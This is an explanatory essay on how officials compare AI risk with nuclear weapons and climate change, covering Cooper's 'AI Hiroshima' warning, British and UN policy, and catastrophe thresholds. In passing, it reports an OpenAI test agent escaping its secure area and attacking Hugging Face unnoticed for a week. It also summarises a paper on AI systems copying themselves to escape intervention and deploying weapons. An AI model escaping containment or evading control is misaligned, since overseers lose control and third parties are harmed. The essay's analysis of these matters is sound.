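# AI as a Hiroshima-scale risk: the comparison with nuclear weapons and climate change in international security

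## What did Britain's foreign secretary mean by an AI Hiroshima?

For several years politicians, scientists and the heads of technology companies have compared the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) with those of nuclear weapons and climate change. Governments have negotiated over both for decades, so people who make the comparison usually also suggest what to copy from that experience and what to avoid. Some people who liken AI to the bomb want AI controlled, while others want their own country to build it first. The comparisons are mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of these models.

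Yvette Cooper made one of the best-known comparisons while she was Britain's foreign secretary. On 6 July 2026 Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, published her essay *Britain's place in the new world order* in its magazine, The World Today. The essay is a general statement of foreign policy. It opens with war in Europe, a closed strait that had pushed up petrol prices, cyberattacks on British firms and people-smuggling gangs, and lists technological change alongside threats such as economic coercion and "a ravaged climate". A short passage on AI made headlines, and Cooper expanded on it in an interview with the Guardian.

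Cooper argued from the history of nuclear weapons, writing that "international agreement came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and began to worry that such weapons might reach "the wrong hands". GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* quotes the passage in full. She concluded that "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." She also forecast that AI may become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns*.

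According to *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI* (2026), a Polish Press Agency report in Nasz Dziennik, the foreign secretary proposed that London lead efforts to build consensus on safety principles and standards with states such as China and the United States. She also argued that global rules allowed people to use nuclear technology safely after the Second World War, and that AI has no such rules.

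Cooper compresses the history. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* notes that the United States proposed United Nations control of nuclear resources in 1946, though this was only a proposal. If states agreed on nuclear weapons only because they had seen Hiroshima, the precedent gives some reason to doubt that they will agree on AI without an AI disaster first. Cooper treats the precedent as a mistake that governments can choose not to repeat, but the analogy alone does not show whether they can.

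She predicted in the Guardian interview that AI would be the "dominant foreign policy issue" of the next two years. According to GMX, she spoke of "malign actors" who would turn the technology against Britain, citing hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war), state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists. She listed AI, climate change, irregular migration and foreign interference as key threats to global security.

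She also wrote that "we should no longer expect the US to play the role it once did," and she wanted a more European NATO and a closer, more settled relationship with the European Union. This is in tension with her hopes for AI, since American companies build many of the leading models. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* pointed out that shared rules are hardest to agree on in the world she described, where the United States pulls back.

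### Deaths, shock or timing

On the morning of 6 August 1945, an American aircraft dropped a single uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It exploded with the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT (15 kilotons). Estimates of the dead range from about 70,000 to about 140,000. American investigators reached the lower figure in the 1940s, and a Japanese-led recount in the 1970s reached the higher one, which covers deaths up to the end of 1945. The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how many soldiers, conscripted labourers and commuters were in the city that morning, and partly because burns and radiation kept killing people for months. A second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days after the first.

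An "AI Hiroshima" could mean that AI might kill as many people as the bomb did. It could also mean that some event involving AI might jolt governments as the bomb did, whatever the number of dead, or that governments should write the rules before any such event. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. If a terrorist group used an AI model to help design a pathogen that killed 100,000 people, but investigators never established the model's part in it, the death toll would match Hiroshima's but governments would learn nothing about AI. An AI-driven attack that froze a large country's payment system for a week might kill hardly anyone, yet finance ministries around the world would want rules within weeks.

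Many news outlets merged the claims. The headline of CNN Indonesia's *Ancaman AI Tanpa Regulasi Disebut Setara Tragedi Bom Hiroshima* (2026) translates roughly as "Threat of AI without regulation called equal to Hiroshima bomb tragedy". TechWeb's Chinese-language *英外交大臣发严厉警告* (2026) said the harm from runaway AI rivalled the Hiroshima blast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* used the phrase "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity". The machine-written summary in the OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, says Cooper warned of "catastrophic risks comparable to nuclear weapons".

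Her quoted words support the point about timing. She uses the verb "wait" in the key sentence, and the sentence before it concerns when agreement came. She credits Hiroshima with demonstrating the technology, because the world "saw" what it could do. On that wording, an AI equivalent is an event that would make governments see what AI can do, so her argument includes the claim about shock as a premise. It doesn't include the claim about deaths. She gives no number and compares no death tolls, and her list of threats includes irregular migration, which hardly anyone would rank by how many people it might kill at once. The Next Web also read her as calling for rules before a catastrophe.

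Cooper's phrase implies something grave, though it leaves open how grave and in what way. If she had wanted only an example of regulation arriving late, she could have chosen a financial crash or an oil spill, and an experienced minister knows that headline writers will pick out the word "Hiroshima".

A few weeks earlier, a retiring member of the House of Lords had made the claim about scale explicitly, calling superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human ability) "a threat analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". The quotation appeared in a June 2026 press release from RUSI, a defence think tank in London. The comparison with nuclear war is a much larger claim than anything in Cooper's published quotations, because a nuclear war could involve thousands of warheads, most of them far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

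The phrase "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity" combines two different sizes of harm. The higher estimate of the Hiroshima death toll, 140,000, is less than 0.002 per cent of the people alive today. Hiroshima was a catastrophe, and the chance of another event of that size is a catastrophic risk. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and Hiroshima did not come near either. Some experts think AI poses an existential risk, and Hiroshima is the wrong comparison for that view.

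### How AI could cause harm on that scale

Cooper did not describe the event she had in mind in any of the remarks quoted in the press. Researchers and officials usually discuss four ways AI could lead to mass harm.

Cyberattack is the most familiar route to such a disaster. AI models can search software for flaws and write the code to exploit them, which lets an attacker hit more targets faster than a human team could. People would die indirectly, when attacks disrupted hospitals, water or power. Cooper's essay appeared after Anthropic, an American AI company, had initially limited the release of its Mythos model because it feared people would use it to find software flaws. The second route is biological weapons. The worry is that a model with a specialist's knowledge could guide an untrained person through work that now requires years of laboratory experience.

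Officials also worry about the speed of military AI. If a system picks targets or advises commanders faster than they can check its output, a false alarm may lead to a battle.

The remaining route is loss of control, in which developers cannot stop an AI system from pursuing aims they did not intend. In a paper covered by SciTechDaily, leading AI scientists described how this might happen. A system could gain people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across server networks to escape intervention. They warned that in open conflict such systems could deploy weapons on their own, including biological ones, and that the worst outcome was human extinction.

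Cooper's phrases "the wrong hands" and "malign actors" refer to people who misuse a tool. They cover the criminal with a hacking model, the terrorist with a pathogen and the hostile state, but not a system that nobody controls. A rule that keeps technology away from bad actors would do little about a well-meaning company that loses control of its own product.

A small example of that other problem came within weeks of the essay. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, the agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on AI risk, told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll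 through the news to find the story. The incident did not hold the world's attention, which an event must do before it can have the political effect that Cooper attributes to Hiroshima.

### A frame, a security claim and a request for consensus

Political scientists would call Cooper's comparison framing, which means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and some responses seem natural. Framing can influence an audience without making any false statements. Comparing AI to Hiroshima emphasizes AI's destructive power and makes international control look like the obvious response. If she had compared it to the steam engine, readers would have thought first about jobs and growth.

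Securitisation, a theory Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), is a stronger move. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as a state or a people, to justify measures that normal politics would not allow. On their account, this is only an attempt at securitisation until the audience accepts it.

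Cooper only partly fits the textbook case. She calls AI a security challenge, perhaps the greatest of the decade, and compares it to Hiroshima, but she proposes ordinary diplomacy. She wanted Britain to use its "convening power" and told the Guardian that it should be "pulling countries together", as quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Berger's campaign is closer to the textbook case. By late July, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a call organised by the campaign group ControlAI for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Even there, the exceptional measures are vague; Berger spoke of guardrails and of investment in British AI.

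Cooper asked for "sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails", a more modest request than the word "rules" in the headlines may suggest. Rules can be binding obligations that states accept under international law, usually by treaty, or soft law, which consists of declarations, principles and pledges that carry political weight but create no legal duty. A government that ignores a declaration risks only embarrassment, while one that breaks a treaty has broken the law, though other states may find it hard to do anything about it. Cooper did not ask for a treaty in any quotation that the press carried. Consensus on principles is soft law, whereas the nuclear agreements that give her comparison its force include binding treaties with inspectors.

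### British policy after July 2026

Cooper's essay came out in the last weeks of Keir Starmer's government. Starmer had resigned as prime minister on 22 June, as Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) records, and Andy Burnham was likely to succeed him. The Next Web read such a sweeping statement at that time as a sign of personal ambition, and noted reports that David Miliband might replace Cooper. Burnham took office on 20 July and moved Cooper to the health department, two weeks after her warning and less than eleven months after she became foreign secretary. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists David Miliband's brother, Ed, as the new foreign secretary.

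The idea outlasted her time as foreign secretary. Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. He also inherited the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models before their release. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, point out that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. That access is the best evidence for Britain's claim to a convening role, but it depends on the American companies that grant it and the American government, which can restrict it.

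The tension became public in September at the United Nations General Assembly. Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get agreement. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported both speeches. In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms, the United States was the member of the audience whose consent mattered most, and it had refused.

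Burnham also did not back a firmer proposal, a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for humans to keep control of AI and for some mandatory requirements before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany and Canada, but Britain had not signed, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and suggested that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly to protect the institute's access to American models. If he is right, Britain is limiting what it asks other countries to sign partly to protect the access that lets it convene them.

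Ed Miliband briefly repeated Cooper's pairing of climate change and AI. In his speech to the Labour conference, *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary* (2026), he described new threats emerging "from the climate crisis to AI". In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and stressed that no single country could meet the challenge alone.

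On 30 November Burnham gave the policy a name and a shape. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
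- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Cooper's worry about AI in the wrong hands still appears, but it comes last, and loss of control comes first. Burnham's main warning was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. He read aloud to the committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute's experts believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they "remain highly uncertain". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

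Burnham also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said its speed and nature suggested that the hackers had used AI tools. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham thought the "tipping point" was already close, and the Downing Street statement makes its case without comparing AI to Hiroshima.

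Like Cooper, the Burnham government wants rules agreed before a disaster, with Britain as convener, but it puts a different danger first. It has also kept to a non-binding approach so far, since the G20 cannot make law and a compact there would normally be a political commitment. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

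Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that his timetable will hold. The politics look more difficult than the timing. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico, describes a plan that has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British government.

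## Which other officials compare AI with nuclear weapons, and what do they ask for?

Heads of government had been mentioning AI and nuclear war together since the spring of 2023, well before Cooper did, but the policies they proposed alongside the comparison have little in common. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, used it that summer to support a new international agency. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used it a few months later in a speech that argued against rushing into regulation.

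Speakers also mean different things by "nuclear". Some compare AI with nuclear weapons, and have in mind the treaties and hotlines that rival states used to manage them. Others compare it with nuclear power, an industry that governments license and inspect. Others draw no analogy but worry about nuclear war itself, and warn against connecting AI to the systems that launch warheads.

### The 2023 statement and the leaders who repeated it

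On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize for research that led to modern AI.

The sentence is a claim about priorities. It doesn't give a probability of extinction or rank AI against nuclear war. It also contains no policy proposal, which is probably why people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Politicians who repeated it had to add their own proposals.

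Sunak responded within a day or so, saying the government was looking at the warning very carefully. On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI safety summit, he returned to the warning and cited the risk of extinction in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but told people not to lose sleep over it. He called for research, announcing a government institute to test AI models, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute, and proposing an expert panel like the one that reports on climate science. He was cautious about legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

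Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She too wanted a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, as part of a global framework that Europe would help to lead. The EU was already negotiating its own binding AI law, so she could leave the global framework vague without leaving European companies unregulated.

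By September 2026 von der Leyen's immediate request was smaller and relied on voluntary efforts by industry. She said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". This went further than the statement, whose signatories had only put the two on one list of priorities. He added that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar idea in May. When the Security Council held its first meeting on AI that July, Guterres named the IAEA again,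 along with the UN's civil aviation agency and the climate panel. The three bodies do very different work; the IAEA has inspectors, for example, while the climate panel only assesses research.

### Guterres's later requests

Guterres later stopped asking for an international AI agency. In September 2024 an advisory body he had appointed published its final report, which did not recommend creating one at that stage. The report proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and the UN has since set up both.

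In June 2024 Guterres said that AI "multiplies the threat of nuclear war", as The Guardian's *Guterres warns humanity on ‘knife’s edge’ as AI raises nuclear war threat* (2024) reported. This warning was about actual nuclear weapons, and he asked that people, not machines, decide on their use. At a Security Council debate in September 2025 he said, "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm." The official summary, United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, includes this line, which newspapers quoted most from that day. He also repeated his request about nuclear weapons and asked for a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

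On 6 July 2026, the day Cooper's essay appeared, Guterres was in Geneva to open the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ajker Patrika's *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* quotes him warning of "runaway speed" and of an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". His comparisons that day were with medicines and toys. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports him saying that medicines must be proven safe before a child takes them and that "We test every toy", whereas AI had reached children before anyone asked what it would do to them. He asked countries to adopt a child safety pledge that sets requirements for AI developers, and to agree on common ways of testing AI systems and on who is responsible when those systems cause harm.

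In the weeks before the General Assembly, employees of AI companies had resigned with warnings, and several company heads had said that development should slow down. On 16 September Guterres told reporters that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", which could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level". AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) notes that he had also warned of an "existential" threat from runaway AI. He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. When asked why the following week's meeting of 193 countries could not serve as an AI summit, he said there was too little time to prepare one.

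Six days later, in his last opening address to the Assembly, Guterres made his most careful nuclear comparison. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) summarises it. He said Cold War rivals had set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe, and that AI demanded "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". He was mostly describing confidence-building measures, steps such as a hotline or an exchange of data that lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting arms. For AI, he asked leading countries to share information about safety risks and cooperate on testing. On this reading, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up anything it was building.

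He also asked for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, which became his main request for the rest of the year. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on governments to begin discussing it. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists shared safety measures, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among its contents. He wanted the framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres has left open whether it would be soft law or part of a treaty.

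In a speech to the Security Council the next day, Guterres named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". He then called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command systems a recipe for catastrophe, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So within two months he had treated nuclear technology as a model of how rivals avoid war, as a model of a well-regulated industry, and as something to keep AI away from. These positions don't conflict, but each leads to a different kind of rule. He has consistently asked for a binding instrument only for a ban on autonomous weapons.

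### Calls for treaties and licences

Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to replace Guterres when he leaves office at the end of December 2026, has made the nuclear comparison more directly than he has. She is a diplomat and former Ecuadorian trade minister, and Tonga nominated her for the post. On 16 September, she told the news agency AFP that states should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

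In Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the interview, A-Baki says the world is close to a third world war, in which AI would be a danger on top of nuclear weapons. She wants humanity to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI, and thinks regulation should be easy to start because everyone now knows AI is a problem. In her view, the United States and China would have to agree on the technology's future. She calls herself a very good friend of Donald Trump, and says he and Xi Jinping are becoming friends and should cooperate instead of competing.

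A-Baki's request is less specific than the headline suggests. She names no treaty or agency, and states have no single set of rules for nuclear weapons that they could extend to AI. She expressed optimism about Trump two days after he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. She was still in the race at the end of November, when Arab News' *UN chief contender proposes single term to break deadlock* (2026) reported her offer to serve only one term.

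Bengio makes the most detailed requests in this record. He holds no government office, but he co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Canada and Germany have just given his non-profit laboratory 300 million Canadian dollars. In mid-September he told AFP that AI was "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", and that the world must govern it through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He described the destruction of humanity as an extreme case and said that shutting down a banking system would already be very serious.

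Yoshua Bengio made a different nuclear comparison when he addressed the Security Council on 23 September. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* asks governments to license frontier AI "like other critical technologies; medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy". Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. They would also have to report security incidents and carry liability insurance. Governments would agree that no company or country should build a system that could cause large-scale harm.

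A licence lets a government control companies on its own territory, and any government could introduce one immediately. It does not cover laboratories in other countries or a government's own military programme, which is presumably why Bengio also wants "international agreements" to guarantee that systems are safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, led with the licensing proposal.

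The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the same session as Bengio. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described company leaders pleading with the UN to control the technology they were designing. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the company leaders themselves asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

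A year earlier, more than 200 people had signed a call for governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", the uses and behaviours of AI that they should prohibit everywhere. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that the signatories included two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. The campaign cited the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1975 ban on biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree when the stakes are high. According to CoinGeek, the campaign pointed out that states concluded both agreements during the Cold War.

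Officials who work on arms control use the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, used it at a conference in Vienna in April 2024 to argue for international rules on autonomous weapons. The following spring, Maigné reported in *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* that people frequently used the phrase about AI as a whole. It refers to the conscience of the people who build a weapon. In keeping with that idea, the experts at the Geneva conference she covered wanted technology companies to help write the rules from the start.

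### Gray rhinos and human control in China

Chinese leaders plainly describe AI as dangerous, mostly without comparing it to nuclear weapons. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, China's senior vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, warned that unchecked competition between countries over AI could become a "gray rhino", a large, visible danger that people ignore. He compared AI safety to a car's brakes, because a driver cannot accelerate confidently without them. He said China was ready to discuss rules with all countries within the United Nations framework.

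A gray rhino is a danger in plain view, which people have time to avoid. With Hiroshima, by contrast, the public could not have responded in advance, because only a small circle knew about the atomic bomb before August 1945. Ding's brake metaphor also suits a government that treats AI as a source of economic growth, since brakes help a driver who wants to go fast.

Xi Jinping's main contribution is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in Beijing in October 2023. It calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and supports discussion of a new institution within the UN framework. In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He made a more specific commitment on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control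 of the decision to use them.

"Human control" can mean different things. Guterres uses nearly the same words; *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "must always be under human control". Western scientists who use the phrase usually mean that developers must be able to stop a system that pursues aims of its own. Chinese officials use it alongside the formula "safe, reliable and controllable", which also covers the state's ability to control what AI systems tell people. A government could sign a statement about human control with either meaning in mind.

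### The American refusal

JD Vance, the American vice-president, set out the opposing view at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. This position is about who should make the rules, so a government could hold it while believing that AI is extremely dangerous.

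Trump's own remarks have varied more. As a candidate in February 2024, he told Fox Business that AI might be the most dangerous thing out there. At the UN in September 2025, he said it could be dangerous as well as great, and offered an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. By 14 September 2026, he was calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" on social media, according to The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He also called attempts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy".

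Trump also rejected "guardrails", the word that Guterres and Burnham like best. The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) adds that he likened the fears to warnings about climate change, which he has long dismissed. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, saw him recasting the safety debate in personal terms.

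A week later Trump told the General Assembly that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He was talking about leadership in AI, though a listener in Beijing could easily have taken the word as researchers use it, to mean AI far beyond human ability. He also said that the United States would monitor the risks while encouraging development. American officials also use a nuclear comparison, the Manhattan Project, to argue for speed.

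The requests compare as follows:

| Speaker | AI compared with | Request | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, 2023 | Pandemics and nuclear war | Testing institute, expert panel | No new law |
| Von der Leyen, 2023 | Pandemics and nuclear war | Expert panel, global framework | Unspecified |
| Guterres, 2023 | Nuclear war | Body on the IAEA model | Agency |
| Guterres, 2026 | Cold War crisis management, nuclear energy | Risk framework with independent oversight | Unspecified; treaty for autonomous weapons only |
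| A-Baki, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | American–Chinese agreement | Unspecified |
| Bengio, 2026 | Nuclear weapons, nuclear energy | Licences, insurance, limits on dangerous systems | National law and treaties |
| Ding, 2025 | A gray rhino, a car without brakes | Rules through the UN | Unspecified |
| Xi, 2023 | No nuclear comparison | Human control, possible UN institution | Unspecified |
| Vance, 2025 | No nuclear comparison | Light regulation | No international rules |
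| Trump, 2026 | A hoax, like climate warnings | American leadership | No international rules |

Bengio makes the clearest request for treaties on frontier AI, but neither he nor the former presidents who backed red lines can sign one. Serving leaders who use nuclear language have mostly asked for panels, frameworks and talks, and when they ask for something binding, it usually concerns weapons. They may ask for little because they expect the US government to refuse more, or because they don't believe the comparison quite as literally as it sounds.

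### What each side says the other gets wrong

Vance's best argument, made in Paris, is that governments should ask whether safety rules requested by a large established company would benefit the public or the company. Heavy compliance costs can keep smaller rivals out of a market, and the heads of the leading laboratories did sign the 2023 statement. But a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. The argument is also weaker against scientists who have no product to sell. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that independent experts had documented the dangerous behaviour of AI agents.

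His evidence was largely the summer's incidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Those incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but not that such a system could end humanity, which is the claim Trump calls a "hoax". Most of what Guterres asked for in 2026, including incident reports and shared tests, would be worth having even if the worst thing AI could do were to close a bank for a week.

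The deeper disagreement is about the AI race. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance asked what would happen if America paused and China did not, and feared that Americans would end up under the sway of Chinese AI. Bengio told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices, mostly by companies. Companies did choose to race, as Bengio says, but one that stops alone may only lose its place to another, so a pause would need to bind both countries. Guterres takes a similar position, calling national action essential and global coordination "indispensable".

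Chinese officials reject the premise that China would refuse to stop. They say the United States damages trust by treating ordinary technology as a security matter, chiefly by limiting chip exports. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, made this point at the Geneva conference that Maigné covered. Asked for one step that would build trust between countries, he said they needed to "define a line of national security" in export controls. The United States replies that advanced chips have military uses, and it would be unlikely to lift the controls in return for a promise it could not check.

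Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, had a different complaint about the language of extinction. She worried that a government which thinks only about catastrophe may neglect people whom AI is already harming. In London in November 2023, on the first day of Sunak's summit, she asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She also accepted that AI might help people make biological weapons.

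Campaigners think the officials who warn about AI ask for too little. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September speeches, then listed steps he thought every country should take immediately, including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. Transformer judged that the red-lines call in 2025 was unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of American opposition.

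### How common the comparison is

The officials in this section were chosen for their memorable remarks, so they are a poor guide to how officials usually talk about AI. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often official speeches on AI compare it with nuclear weapons. Political scientists maintain a public collection of the speeches countries have given in the General Assembly's annual debate since 1946, which could be used for such a count.

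Such a count would need human readers, because a search for "nuclear" near "artificial intelligence" would count Guterres's remarks on reactors, launch decisions and the Cold War the same way. It would also pick up speeches that discuss the two subjects in neighbouring paragraphs without comparing them. A statement by Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, is harder to classify. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another during Pakistan's conflict with India that May, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He meant that AI had made a confrontation between nuclear powers more dangerous.

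Existing studies measure official discussion of AI more broadly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by about 21 per cent in 2024 and had grown ninefold since 2016. That count includes every mention of AI, whatever the topic. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach closely read the early national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as an inevitable and massively disruptive development to which their country had to respond. These strategies predate the 2023 statement, so they cannot show whether it changed official language.

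## How do the three risks compare in size and likelihood?

In 2023, António Guterres ranked the risk from AI as equal to that of nuclear war but gave no figure for either. Modellers have estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear exchange, the World Health Organization (WHO) has projected deaths from a warmer climate, and forecasters have put probabilities on an AI catastrophe. These estimates cover different harms over different periods, and the people who made them disagree about what a catastrophe is.

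### What counts as a catastrophe

American state law sets the lowest threshold for catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident in which a frontier model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries in the bill it passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

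Hiroshima's toll, on the higher estimate of 140,000, is 2,800 times California's threshold of 50 deaths, which the crash of one full airliner would exceed. A low threshold makes sense in a law that mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, because legislators want those duties to apply to risks far smaller than the destruction of a city. But when a company tells a regulator that it manages catastrophic risk and a minister warns the public of catastrophic risk, they may mean events that differ in size by a factor of thousands.

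Forecasters use a much higher threshold for catastrophe than the Californian law does. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. In its large 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed a tenth of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the number in the Californian law.

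### Deaths in a nuclear war

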